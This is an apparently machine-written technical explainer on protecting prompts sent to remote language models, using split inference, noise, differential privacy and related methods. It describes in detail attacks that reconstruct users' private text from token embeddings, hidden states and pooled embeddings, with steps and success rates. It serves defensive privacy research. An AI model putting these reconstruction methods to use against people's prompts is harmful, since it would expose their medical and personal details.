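# Input privatisation for language model APIs: noise, differential privacy, adversarial training and representation fusion

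## The setting: a private prompt, a client device and a remote model

Input privatisation is the practice of altering a prompt, or a numerical representation of it, on the user's own device before sending it to a remote language model. The model should still do its task about as well, but the company that runs it should no longer be able to read the original easily. This is needed because most people do not run large models themselves. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, give two reasons: phones and embedded devices lack the memory and computing power, and vendors have a commercial interest in keeping their models to themselves. Users therefore send their text, including medical questions and diary entries, to a server.

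Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, call this concern prompt privacy. Their definition covers the query and anything attached to it, such as documents, images or code, but excludes attacks that extract a model's training data. Saha and Sinha (2025), in *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches*, describe two defences against those attacks. Differentially private training limits each training example's influence on the model's weights and masks it with noise, while unlearning tries to stop a finished model from reproducing a chosen passage. Neither protects a secret that someone later types into the model, because the server receives it whatever the weights contain.

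Consider a short medical question:

> I'm Maria Keller, 67, and I take warfarin. Can I take ibuprofen for my knee?

The prompt contains a name, an age and a drug. A useful answer depends on the drug, because warfarin is a blood thinner and taking ibuprofen with it raises the risk of bleeding. The age matters somewhat, and the name is irrelevant.

### From text to hidden states

Before a language model processes text, a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a number from a fixed vocabulary. A common word like "take" is usually a single token, while "warfarin" may be several. The model then replaces each number with a vector. vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, a documentation page for an open-source program that serves models, describes this step as a look-up in a learned table, the embedding matrix. Each vocabulary entry has one row in the matrix,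 called its token embedding. The matrix in Mistral 7B, a small open model, has about 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers each.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Write x₁, …, xₙ for the tokens of the prompt, e(x) for the embedding of token x, and Bⱼ for the j-th layer. Then:

H₀ = [e(x₁), …, e(xₙ)]

Hⱼ = Bⱼ(Hⱼ₋₁)

Each row of Hⱼ is the hidden state of one token position after j layers. Within a layer, an attention step carries information between positions, and a feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. The attention step matters for privacy because a token's embedding is the same in every prompt that contains the token, whereas its hidden state also depends on the surrounding words (in chat models, only the earlier words).

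After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into a score for every vocabulary entry, picks the next token, appends it and repeats until the answer is complete. Some services instead combine the hidden states into a single vector for the whole text, called a pooled embedding, for use in search or classification.

### Where encryption in transit stops

With an ordinary hosted model, all of these steps run on the server, so the server needs the text. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption behind HTTPS, protects the prompt in transit, for example from a stranger on the same network. It does not protect the prompt from the vendor, as *LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) points out, because the vendor holds the other end of the connection and has to decrypt the request before a tokeniser can run. Maria Keller's question is then plain text on machines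 she does not control. When a request goes to one of OpenAI's American or European regional addresses, its subcontractor Cloudflare ends the TLS connection and decrypts the request inside the chosen region, according to OpenAI's documentation.

How long a provider keeps a prompt depends on the contract. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, including for its embeddings service. According to *API and data retention*, Anthropic does not keep conversation content by default, except for certain models, including Claude Fable 5.2, that require 30 days of retention. Under any arrangement, Anthropic may also keep flagged exchanges for up to two years.

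Some customers can obtain zero data retention, which OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) defines as not retaining prompts or responses after the company has processed the request. This promise covers only storage, so the text still reaches the server in readable form, and software there may inspect it. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, for example, real-time safety classifiers run on all traffic, including that of customers with zero retention. Users who trust the contract may need nothing more, but input privatisation is for those who would rather not depend on it.

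### Three interfaces

The client is the user's device, which holds the private text, and the server is the remote machine that runs the model. The client's options for protecting the text depend on what the server accepts. The trusted side can include more than the user's device. For example, when a bank relays its customers' questions to an outside model, Ganesh and colleagues count the bank's infrastructure as trusted, so the bank could privatise the text.

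Most commercial chat services offer a text-only API, so the client can protect a prompt only by changing its words. Sending token numbers instead of words does not help when the tokeniser is public, because anyone can convert the numbers back. The server also writes the answer, and answers tend to repeat the question. A warning about bleeding on warfarin reveals the drug even if the client disguised it in the prompt.

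A service can return embeddings or accept them, and the privacy consequences are nearly opposite. OpenAI's *Create embeddings* describes an endpoint that takes text or token numbers and returns a pooled embedding. The operator therefore receives the full text, and the embedding creates a further exposure if the client passes it on, for example to a company that hosts a search database. With vLLM, the client can instead look up the token embeddings itself and send the resulting table of numbers in place of the prompt. Operators must switch this option on, and the vLLM project advises doing so only for trusted users because a table of the wrong shape can crash the server, which makes the option poorly suited to a public API.

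NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings*, which documents the same feature in the company's Dynamo serving software, describes it as a significant gain in privacy and data security. The gain is small if the client sends the embeddings unaltered. For an open model, each vector is a copy of a row in a public table, so anyone with the table can find the row and recover the token. The server also generates the answer and returns it as ordinary text. NVIDIA caps the decoded input at 10 MB, which is a little over 600 tokens for vectors of 4,096 numbers at the recommended 32-bit precision.

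Split inference moves part of the model to the client. In Fan and Wang's protocol, the client holds the embedding matrix and the first few layers, computes the hidden states at the cut, and sends only those to the server. The server runs the remaining layers and selects the next token. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy in healthcare language models, suggests this kind of partition for clinical apps, so that the device processes a patient's age and condition before anything goes to the cloud. The client can also run the embedding step alone, as in Split-and-Denoise, which *Differentially Private and Communication Efficient Large Language Model Split Inference* (2026) uses as its example. This arrangement is equivalent to a server that accepts embeddings.

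In this two-part split, the server still produces the answer and can read it. A three-part split prevents this by running the last layers on the client. Cunningham (2026), in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, built such a system for Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers. A local graphics card ran the embedding step, the first two and last two layers, and the conversion to tokens. A rented cloud machine ran the 28 layers in between. For each token, the client sent one vector of about 8 KB and received another, and a 100-token prompt took about 800 KB at the start. The server stored the intermediate attention results of earlier tokens, so the client did not have to resend their vectors.

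Splitting the model adds a network round trip for every generated token. In Cunningham's measurements, one token took about 120 milliseconds, of which 77 were network delay, for a rate of roughly 8 tokens a second. The same local card could run the entire model at about 39 tokens a second. For a model this small, splitting saves memory (the local part needed 2 GB) but slows generation, so the reason to split is to run models that do not fit on the client.

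Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*, find the same choice in training, where a two-part split sends the training labels to the server. A language model's labels are the input text shifted by one position, so the server receives the raw text. Keeping the last layers on the client avoids this but doubles the traffic.

| Interface | What the client sends | What the server ends up with |
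|---|---|---|
| Text-only API | Words or token numbers | Prompt text and answer text |
| Service that returns embeddings | Words or token numbers | Prompt text and pooled embedding |
| Service that accepts embeddings | One token embedding per token | Token embeddings and answer text |
| Split inference, two parts | Hidden states after the first layers | Hidden states and answer text |
| Split inference, three parts | Hidden states after the first layers | Hidden states at both ends of its own layers |

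In every row, a network eavesdropper sees only encrypted traffic, with its size and timing. The server also sees the size and timing, and that someone made a request. Agyemang and colleagues exclude such information from what they try to protect. Where the client sends one vector per token, the number of vectors also reveals the length of the prompt.

### The honest-but-curious server

Most research on these methods assumes an honest-but-curious server. The server follows the protocol and returns correct results, but its operator tries to learn the text from what it receives. For Agyemang and colleagues, this means a vendor that does not target particular users but logs requests, may keep them for debugging or training, and may have to hand them over under subpoena. Someone other than the vendor may therefore try to read a stored prompt later, with better tools.

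The assumption restricts what the server does, but papers differ considerably on how much the server knows. Fan and Wang give it ample computing power and every weight in the model, including the client's layers and the embedding matrix. Cunningham assumes that the server lacks the client's layers, but concedes that this fails for a public model such as Mistral 7B, whose weights anyone can download, unless the client has first altered its own layers through private fine-tuning. A defence that works only against the less informed server depends on keeping those layers secret, and they are not secret if the vendor supplied them.

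It is prudent to assume that the server's operator knows the client's encoder (the software that turns text into vectors on the device) and the privatisation method, including its settings, but not the random numbers drawn for a particular prompt. The operator can soon get hold of software that is distributed to every user. It can also obtain text that resembles the user's. Collections of medical questions, for example, are easy to find, and Fan and Wang test on one called iCliniq, which contains 7,321 dialogues between patients and doctors. The operator can run such text through a copy of the encoder to produce as many matched pairs of words and vectors as it likes, then train a reconstruction attack on them.

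The vendor can also know things about the user from outside the prompt. Agyemang and colleagues note that if the vendor already has the user's employer on a billing record, removing the company's name from the prompt does not hide it. An actively malicious server, which might return corrupted results, calls for other defences such as cryptographic checks on the computation.

### Hiding the text, a word or an attribute

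"Private" can mean at least three things for the warfarin question. Text privacy means the server cannot reconstruct the sentence. Word privacy means it cannot recover particular words, such as "Keller" or "warfarin". Attribute privacy means it cannot infer facts about the person, such as age or illness, whether or not the prompt states them. Ganesh and colleagues annotated 31 papers on prompt privacy by what each sought to protect. Eleven sought to protect the whole prompt, seven its embeddings, two personal identifiers, and only one the user's attributes.

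Success on one count does not guarantee success on the others. Ganesh and colleagues describe a mechanism that replaces a medication's name with that of a similar drug. The server cannot be confident which drug the user takes, but the substitute still reveals a lot about the condition. Replacing "warfarin" with "apixaban", another blood thinner, would hide the original word but still expose the illness. Deleting "67" has much the same weakness, since a blood thinner and a sore knee already suggest an older person.

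Conversely, text can reveal a sensitive fact without containing a specific word that could be removed. Agyemang and colleagues tested a tool that detects identifiers such as names and addresses and replaces them with placeholders. In text full of explicit identifiers, the tool left 15.3% of the sensitive passages wholly or partly intact. In text that identified people only by description, such as a finance chief whose wife works for the competitor, it left 95.0%. These figures exaggerate the contrast because they count a passage if any run of four characters survived. The shares that survived completely intact were 7.0% and 11.4%.

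### Four families of method

Word replacement swaps tokens in the prompt for others, usually chosen at random with a preference for similar meanings. Noise methods add random numbers to token embeddings or hidden states. Adversarial training adjusts the client's encoder against a simulated attacker until the attacker does badly on the encoder's output. Representation fusion merges the vectors of several tokens, or pulls them towards shared centres, so that one vector no longer corresponds to one word.

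Of the four families, only word replacement works with a text-only API; the other three need a server that accepts vectors. Papers sometimes classify the same method differently. *OSNIP* (2026) puts TextObfuscator, which clusters vectors, under text sanitisation with word-replacement methods, while Saha and Sinha group it with TextFusion, which merges vectors. None of the four families ensures that only the client can read the prompt and the answer, which is the standard that *Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference in Practice* (Andreoletti, Rudi and colleagues, 2026) applies to cryptography and secure hardware.

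## First check: how much an unprotected representation gives away

Before choosing a way to protect a prompt, it makes sense to measure what the server could recover from the client's unaltered vectors. This measurement shows how much a defence has to remove. It also tests the attack, since an attack that fails on unaltered vectors would make any defence look effective. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *LLM-Attack Suite*, therefore accept a defence only if the same family of attack has recovered text from the same system without the defence.

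### Token embeddings: the nearest-neighbour attack

The nearest-neighbour attack reverses the look-up that turned tokens into embeddings. For each received vector z, the attacker measures the distance to every row of the embedding matrix and picks the token whose row is closest:

x̂ = argminᵥ ‖z − e(v)‖

Here v runs over the whole vocabulary. *Split-and-Denoise* (2023) uses this formula with Euclidean distance, while other papers compare the angles between vectors. If the client hasn't changed the vectors, the distance to the correct row is zero, so the attack can fail only where two tokens have identical rows. For Mistral 7B, each token takes about 32,000 comparisons, which is trivial for a modern computer.

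The attack also works on embeddings that have been somewhat altered. According to *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026), nearest-neighbour matching is so reliable because token embeddings in a space of thousands of dimensions tend to be nearly perpendicular to one another. A vector has to move a long way before another token becomes the closest.

Hidden states are harder to look up, because they also depend on the surrounding words and no public table lists them. But this dependence is still weak after the first layer. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (Luo, Yu and Xiao, 2025) compared the first-layer hidden states of "Look at the dog sitting on the floor" and "Look at the cat sitting on the floor" in GPT-2 and Llama 3.2. The states differed greatly at the fourth word and only slightly at the words after it. States for the same token therefore form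 a cluster, whatever words came before.

An attacker can use these clusters to build a substitute table. Luo and colleagues sent each vocabulary token through GPT-2 once, in a random context, and matched the target's hidden states against the results. This recovered 77% of tokens at layer 2, 45% at layer 10, 29% at layer 20 and 11% at layer 30. Based on these figures alone, running more layers on the client would seem to protect the prompt.

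### Hidden states: trying every token in turn

An attacker who has the model's weights can easily compute the exact hidden states of any guessed prompt, so they don't need an approximate table. The difficulty seems to be the number of possible prompts, which is V^N for a vocabulary of V tokens and a prompt of N tokens.

Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, avoid this search by using the one-way attention of chat models. The hidden state at each position depends only on the token there and the tokens before it, so the attacker can settle the first token without knowing anything about the rest:

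1. Run every vocabulary token through the client's layers as a one-token prompt. Keep the token whose hidden state matches the first received vector.
2. Place that token before every vocabulary token and run the resulting two-token prompts. Keep the one whose second hidden state matches the second received vector.
3. Extend the recovered text by one position in the same way until the last vector.

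In Maria Keller's question, an attacker who reaches the drug name already knows the words "and I take". The attacker only has to find which of the V tokens in the vocabulary comes next, and then the next piece of the word. Each position takes at most V trials, so a prompt of N tokens takes at most V times N. For a 50-token prompt and Llama 3.1's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, that is about 6.4 million trials, compared with roughly 10²⁵⁵ possible prompts.

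This saving depends on finding only one or very few matches at each position. If M tokens matched every time, the attacker would have to follow about M to the power N candidate texts. Exact equality is too strict a test, because graphics cards may add numbers in a different order on different runs and round them differently. Thomas and colleagues therefore accept a token when its hidden state is within a small distance of the received one, and take the closest token if none is.

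The attack also uses a language model to guess which tokens are likely to come next, and tries those first. This cuts the average number of trials per position from half the vocabulary to about 100. Together, this ordering and the reuse of earlier computations reduce the time to recover a 50-token prompt from many hours to about two minutes.

The attack was tested on 1,000 web texts, cut to at most 50 tokens, at layers 1, 6, 11, 16, 21 and 26. It recovered every prompt perfectly at all six layers of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, it recovered every prompt up to layer 16, 99.9% at layer 21 and 99.7% at layer 26. The few errors mostly came from the shortcut. A likely but wrong token sometimes passed the distance test before the search reached the right one, around odd line breaks or accidentally repeated words. Smaller trials with prompts of more than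 200 tokens gave similar results.

### Why only one token matches

These results suggest that different prompts practically never share a hidden state. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove a version of this. Their theorem covers chat-style models with one-way attention, a finite vocabulary and a limited prompt length, built from smooth functions of a kind called real-analytic. The starting weights must come from a continuous random distribution, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Write r(s; θ) for the final hidden state at the last position of prompt s, given trained weights θ. Then, with probability one,

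s ≠ s′ ⇒ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

for all prompts s and s′ within the length limit. A map with this property is injective.

The proof treats the squared distance between the two prompts' hidden states as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. Random starting weights have zero probability of falling in a set with no volume, and they show that gradient steps cannot map a region with volume into such a set. Since there are finitely many prompts, the result holds for all pairs at once.

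The same team searched for collisions in trained models. They compared about 5 billion pairs drawn from 100,000 prompts and found none. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. They also built an attack, SipIt, which works position by position like that of Thomas and colleagues but uses gradients to decide which tokens to try. It recovered all 100 of its 20-token test prompts from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. SipIt needs the hidden state at every position. The theorem implies that the last hidden state alone identifies the prompt, but the team offers no efficient way to recover the prompt from it.

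The theorem assumes exact arithmetic and can fail when values are rounded. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) found no collisions in Llama 3 and Qwen models at full precision or with hidden states rounded to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a modest number of collisions, mostly in deeper layers.

A more important limit for privatisation is that the theorem applies only to unaltered states. Once the client adds random noise, two different prompts can produce the same vector. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SipIt still works if the noise at each position is shorter than half the distance between the two closest candidate states there. If those distances are similar to the 0.001 they measured after the first layer of Llama 3.1, this guarantee covers very little noise. An attack may still succeed with more noise, but the theorem doesn't show whether it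 will.

### Recovering all positions at once

Trying tokens one by one requires a separate search at every position. In the ActInv attack, Fan, Wang and colleagues search for the whole prompt together. They replace the unknown tokens with adjustable vectors, one per position, and run these through a copy of the client's layers. Then they measure how far the output is from the received hidden states and use gradients to adjust the vectors so that the difference shrinks. With F for the client's layers and H for what the server received, the attacker solves

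Ĥ₀* = argmin distance(F(Ĥ₀), H)

over all possible inputs Ĥ₀. After 2,000 adjustments, a nearest-neighbour search turns each vector into a token.

Fan and colleagues tested ActInv with five blocks on the client. For Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, precision (the share of recovered tokens that were right) and recall (the share of original tokens recovered) both exceeded 98% on general questions and medical dialogues. The weakest result was recall of about 92% on Falcon3-1B. On Qwen3-8B, recovering a prompt took 7.2 minutes on average on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. Fan and colleagues also compared ActInv with SipIt on prompts cut to a tenth of their length. The two were almost equally accurate, but ActInv took 0.78 minutes and SipIt took 4.92.

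Injectivity, the property that identical hidden states imply identical prompts, gives ActInv less theoretical support than Fan and colleagues argue. The theorem compares sequences of real tokens, but ActInv searches through arbitrary vectors, and a vector that belongs to no token might produce nearly the same hidden states as the true prompt. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) reports something similar in GPT-2, where the search sometimes settled on a vector that matched well but whose nearest token was wrong.

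Such errors were often near misses. Słowikowski and Majewski tried to recover 10-token prompts from the model's last layer, using an extra run of the model to check the tokens nearest to each solution. They recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly when they checked up to 2,000 tokens per position. Checking up to 10,000, with twice as many search steps, raised this to 97.5%. Most failures involved common function words, while the attack recovered content words almost perfectly. This is bad for Maria Keller because an attacker is more likely to miss "and" than "warfarin".

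The attacker can also check a reconstruction without seeing the original text, by running the recovered tokens through the model and comparing the resulting hidden states with the received ones. In the GPT-2 experiments, the accumulated mismatch for correct and incorrect prompts differed by about ten orders of magnitude. An attacker can therefore keep the good reconstructions and spend more time on the rest.

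### Whether deeper layers protect the prompt

Gradient-based search gets harder with depth because each extra layer multiplies the gradients that guide it. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) found that these gradients reached around 10¹² at layer 8. Their direct attack, which adjusts the embeddings much as ActInv does, became unreliable in deeper layers.

The alternative, token basis selection, limits how the unknown embeddings can change. The attacker applies a standard factorisation (singular value decomposition) to the embedding matrix to get a set of perpendicular directions, 4,096 of them for Llama 3 8B. The attacker then writes each unknown embedding as a weighted sum of these directions and adjusts the weights, using a function that keeps the result within bounds. This keeps the gradients at a manageable size.

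Dong and colleagues tried both attacks on short prompts in Llama 2, which has 32 layers. F1 combines precision and recall into one score out of 100.

| Layer | Attack | Token F1 | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Direct | 88.2 | 52.6% |
| 8 | Direct | 87.9 | 6.1% |
| 8 | Token basis | 82.6 | 48.2% |
| 16 | Token basis | 69.1 | 31.7% |
| 24 | Token basis | 75.3 | 27.4% |
| 32 | Token basis | 56.0 | 4.0% |

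The attack also works on long texts. Dong and colleagues recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt from the middle layer of Llama 3 8B with an F1 of 86.88. None of their long Llama 3 reconstructions was perfect, but many mistakes were close in meaning to the original words, such as "boyfriend" for "friend".

The decline in the table probably reflects the search method more than any loss of text from the hidden states. Thomas and colleagues recovered 99.7% of prompts perfectly at layer 26 of Llama 3.1, where a gradient-based attack would be expected to do poorly. Running more layers on the client therefore makes some attacks weaker or slower, but it does not protect against a server that has the weights and can try tokens one at a time.

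The choice of measure can also make depth look more protective than it is. Politis and Pappas attacked 32-token Wikipedia passages in GPT-2. Moving the cut from layer 3 to layer 6 lowered the token recovery rate only from 97.4% to 94.2%, but the share of passages recovered without error fell from 43.1% to 13.7%. Small error rates compound over a passage. If each token independently had a 94.2% chance of being right, about 15% of 32-token passages would be perfect. A reconstruction of Maria Keller's question with one wrong preposition would count as a failure if every token had to be right, although it would expose her name, age and medicine.

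The kind of text may affect how many tokens an attacker can recover more than a few layers' difference in depth does. With a simpler attack at layer 6 of GPT-2, Politis and Pappas recovered 63% of tokens in Wikipedia text, 65% in source code and 100% in synthetic clinical notes. The notes were generated from templates, so real records would probably be less predictable. Still, anyone measuring the leak should test on text similar to their own users' prompts.

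### What each attacker must have

| Attack | What the attacker needs besides the received vectors |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour on token embeddings | The embedding matrix |
| Nearest neighbour on hidden states | A way to run chosen tokens through the client's layers |
| Vocabulary matching and SipIt | The weights of the client's layers, in a model with one-way attention |
| ActInv | The weights of the client's layers and the embedding matrix |
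| Token basis selection | The same weights, and the number of the layer where the client cuts the model |
| Trained classifier | Many pairs of known tokens and their hidden states |

For an open model, anyone can download everything in the first five rows. Keeping the weights secret blocks the exact attacks, but an attacker who can use the client's software can still collect pairs and train on them. Luo and colleagues trained a classifier to name the token behind each hidden state, with about 200 examples per token, and recovered more than 90% of tokens in most settings. (InvBert, covered in the section on testing defences, also learns from pairs.)

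Such a classifier's accuracy depends on its training text. At layer 32 of GPT-2, one trained on Wikipedia recovered 98% of tokens in other Wikipedia text but only 61% in a set of questions and answers, where about a quarter of the tokens were new to it. Luo and colleagues largely solved this by adding random sequences containing the missing tokens to the training data. But Fan and colleagues reached only 43% when they ran Luo and colleagues' attack on Qwen3-8B, so the 90% figure may not carry over to other models or set-ups.

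Fine-tuning the client's layers privately is another way to withhold the weights, but the evidence on it is mixed. Politis and Pappas fine-tuned GPT-2 on a small set of documents. At layer 6, an attacker with the exact fine-tuned layers recovered 94.8% of tokens, and one with only the public version recovered 94.2%. Larger changes appear to help more. Dong and colleagues attacked a medical version of Llama 3 by building an approximate copy from the public model, and their best F1 on mental-health prompts was 43.

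They did better without copying the model. They collected pairs of hidden states and text from Llama 3.1, then trained a translation model to turn the hidden states into text. It reached an F1 of 96.9 on short prompts similar to its training data and 65.8 on longer, more varied instructions. Privately fine-tuning the client therefore offers little protection against an attacker who can query it with similar text.

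### Pooled embeddings

An attacker cannot work through a pooled embedding position by position. The attacker here is someone who has the vector but not the text, such as the host of a search database.

Morris and colleagues introduced the standard attack, vec2text, in 2023. The attacker runs a large collection of ordinary text through the embedding service and uses the resulting pairs to train two models, an inverter and a corrector. The inverter turns an embedding into a rough guess at the text. The attacker then embeds this guess with the same service. The corrector takes the guess, its embedding, the target embedding and the difference between the two embeddings, and produces a better guess. The attacker repeats the correction until the guess's embedding stops getting closer to the target. In the best reported setting, the attack recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

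*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) applies the method to two commercial models and an older open one, GTR-base. It uses 800 texts in each of five categories, all 60 to 80 characters long. Maria Keller's question, at 76 characters, is within that range. The table gives the share of texts that the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capitalisation and surrounding spaces.

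| Type of text | GTR-base | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 47.4% | 31.6% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 24.5% | 18.5% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1% | 19.8% | 12.6% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 14.4% | 9.9% |
| Short code snippets | 6.0% | 9.8% | 7.0% |

The attack reconstructed nearly half of the health-related texts word for word from the OpenAI model's representations. Elaasar and Lopes selected these texts by keyword from instructions rather than patient records, and many may have followed stock forms such as "What are the symptoms of...", which a language model can partly guess. The study did not measure how often the attack recovered names or numbers, so it does not show whether "Keller" or "67" would be recovered. Inexact reconstructions were usually still close to the original in meaning,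 except for code.

The attack might exceed these rates with more training, more rounds of correction or a wider search. Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five rounds and kept only one guess at each round. They trained the attack on web passages, a different kind of text from any they tested it on.

The training is an obstacle for a casual attacker. For OpenAI's model, it took more than 60 hours on five graphics cards and used about 8.8 million passages. Newer attacks need much less preparation. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) presents a method that recovers the main meaning of a text without training a separate inverter for each embedding model. *ALGEN* (2025) trains a text generator on the attacker's own embeddings, then uses a small amount of leaked data to map the victim's embeddings into the same space.

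According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), a still newer attack called Zero2Text needs only a stolen vector and ordinary access to the victim's embedding service, with no other leaked data. A ready-made language model generates candidate sentences, and the attacker queries the service to learn how its vectors relate to those of a local model. The attacker then uses that relation to score further candidates against the stolen vector.

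## Setting the privacy guarantee: differential privacy for text

An attack shows how much text one attacker can recover, but a later attacker may recover more. Differential privacy limits what anyone can infer from the client's message, whatever method they use. It was developed for statistical databases, where a trusted organisation holds everyone's records and adds noise to the answers it publishes. In local differential privacy, users randomise their own data before sending it, so they don't need a trusted organisation.

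### Local differential privacy

Let M be the client's randomised procedure, x and x′ any two inputs, and y any output. M satisfies local differential privacy with parameter ε if, for every choice of x, x′ and y,

Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) = y]

With ε = 0, the output does not depend on the user's text. As ε grows, the output can depend more on that text.

*When differential privacy meets NLP* (Habernal, 2021) mentions an interpretation of ε in which seeing the output can change an observer's odds between two inputs by a factor of at most e^ε. Suppose the server's operator thinks Maria Keller is equally likely to take warfarin or apixaban. After seeing the output, the operator can be at most 73% sure of either drug with ε = 1, 95% with ε = 3, and 99.995% with ε = 10. The guarantee limits only what the message adds, so no value of ε helps if the operator was already sure from a billing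 record.

### Keeping or swapping a token

Randomised response, a survey technique from 1965, is the simplest way to meet the definition. Respondents flip a coin to decide whether to answer truthfully or at random, so no single answer proves anything. *Extremal Mechanisms for Local Differential Privacy* (2014) gives the version for k possible values. The client keeps the true value with probability

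e^ε / (k − 1 + e^ε)

and otherwise picks one of the other k − 1 values uniformly. The true value is then exactly e^ε times as likely to come out as any particular alternative.

For a prompt, the values are the tokens in the vocabulary. The table shows how often the true token is kept with a vocabulary of 30,000 and with 20 candidates.

| ε | Largest change in odds (e^ε) | Token survives, 30,000 candidates | Token survives, 20 candidates |
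|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.009% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 20 | 0.07% | 51% |
| 10.3 | about 30,000 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 15 | 3.3 million | 99% | over 99.99% |

At ε = 3 with the full vocabulary, about one token in 1,500 stays unchanged, so the server would receive a random list of words. Half the tokens stay unchanged at an ε of about 10.3, but at that level the guarantee allows the odds to change by a factor of 30,000.

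No other mechanism with the same ε can keep more tokens unchanged on average. If a token stays unchanged with probability p, every other token must change into it with probability at least p/e^ε. Each token's output probabilities must add up to one, so with 30,000 possible tokens, little probability is left for keeping each one unchanged.

The client can preserve more of the meaning by shrinking the candidate set. If it replaces "warfarin" only with one of 20 medicines, the word stays unchanged about half the time at ε = 3, and any substitute is still a medicine. But the guarantee then covers only those 20 words. The server learns that the original was one of them, because it can rule out any word that could not have produced the output it received. No finite ε limits how well the server can distinguish "warfarin" from a word with a completely different candidate set.

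### Metric differential privacy

The other way out is to protect similar inputs more strongly than dissimilar ones. Metric differential privacy replaces ε with ε times a distance d:

Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) = y]

If d equals 1 for every pair of different inputs, this reduces to the local definition. Chatzikokolakis, Andrés and colleagues explain the idea with locations in *Broadening the scope of Differential Privacy using metrics*. Someone may not mind revealing that they are in Paris rather than New York, but may want to hide where in Paris they are. An observer who already knows that the person is in a small neighbourhood can learn little more about their exact position.

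For words, d is usually the distance between embeddings. Suppose "warfarin" is 2 units from "apixaban" and 8 from "bicycle". With ε = 1, the output can change the odds between the two drugs by a factor of at most 7.4, but it can change the odds between "warfarin" and "bicycle" by a factor of almost 3,000. The server may therefore learn that Maria Keller takes a blood thinner without being sure which one.

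Feyisetan, Drake and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving Textual Analysis via Calibrated Multivariate Perturbations*, accept this leak because the local definition gives every word in the vocabulary a real chance of replacing every other. Few of those replacements would preserve the meaning. Their mechanism, on which many later methods build, treats each word separately:

1. Look up the word's embedding, a vector of n numbers.
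2. Choose a random direction by drawing n numbers from a standard normal distribution and scaling the resulting vector to length 1.
3. Draw a length from a gamma distribution with shape n and scale 1/ε, whose mean is n/ε.
4. Add a vector of that direction and length to the embedding, and output the word whose embedding is closest to the result.

With 300 dimensions and ε = 10, the noise has an average length of 30 and a standard deviation of 1.7, so it is almost never close to zero. With 50 dimensions and the same ε, the average length is 5.

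The proof starts from the noise's density, which is proportional to exp(−ε‖z‖), where ‖z‖ is the noise's length. By the triangle inequality, moving the starting point from one word's embedding to another's changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^(ε·d). Choosing the closest word in step 4 doesn't weaken the guarantee, because no computation on the output can weaken it unless that computation uses the original input again. This property, called post-processing, also covers anything the server does later. An attacker with a powerful language model may still guess the original words correctly, but only to the extent the bound allows.

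Users can't tell from the formula what ε = 10 means for real words, so Feyisetan and colleagues measured it. They ran the mechanism 1,000 times per word and counted how often the word came out unchanged and how many different words appeared. With 50-dimensional GloVe embeddings (a public set of word vectors) and ε = 5, every word produced at least 300 different outputs, and no word came out unchanged more than 500 times.

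The replacements often stayed on topic. At a setting where words stayed unchanged about 50 times in 1,000 on average, "hockey" became "futsal" or "broomball". At about 300 in 1,000, it became "nhl". This suited Feyisetan and colleagues, who wanted to hide who had written a text and assumed that its general meaning should be kept, but in a medical prompt the general meaning may be what needs to be hidden.

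### From one word to the whole prompt

The ε values of separate releases add up, a property called composition. If the client randomises each of 100 tokens with ε = 3, the guarantee for the whole prompt is ε = 300. Seeing the randomised text may then change the odds between two entirely different prompts by a factor of up to e^300, or about 10^130, which is too large to be a useful limit.

The smaller number, ε = 3, still applies when two prompts differ in only one token, because randomising the other tokens gives the same distribution for both. The total ε is 6 for a two-word name and 45 for all 15 words of Maria Keller's question. The relevant total therefore depends on how many words would have to change to hide a given fact, and a medical condition may affect much of a prompt.

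Per-word ε values add up to large totals over real documents. Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*, worked with Yelp reviews that averaged about 209 words and posts from a mental-health forum that averaged 305. A per-word ε of 10 corresponds to a document total of 2,086 for the reviews and 3,049 for the posts.

A client can instead fix the total privacy budget and divide it among the words, as Meisenbacher and colleagues did. Long texts then get much more noise per word than short ones. For example, a total budget of 3 divided among 100 words leaves 0.03 each, and at that level randomised response over a full vocabulary chooses words almost uniformly at random.

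If the client randomises the same prompt again for a second request, the server gets two noisy copies, and their ε values also add up. Resending the first noisy copy does not increase the total.

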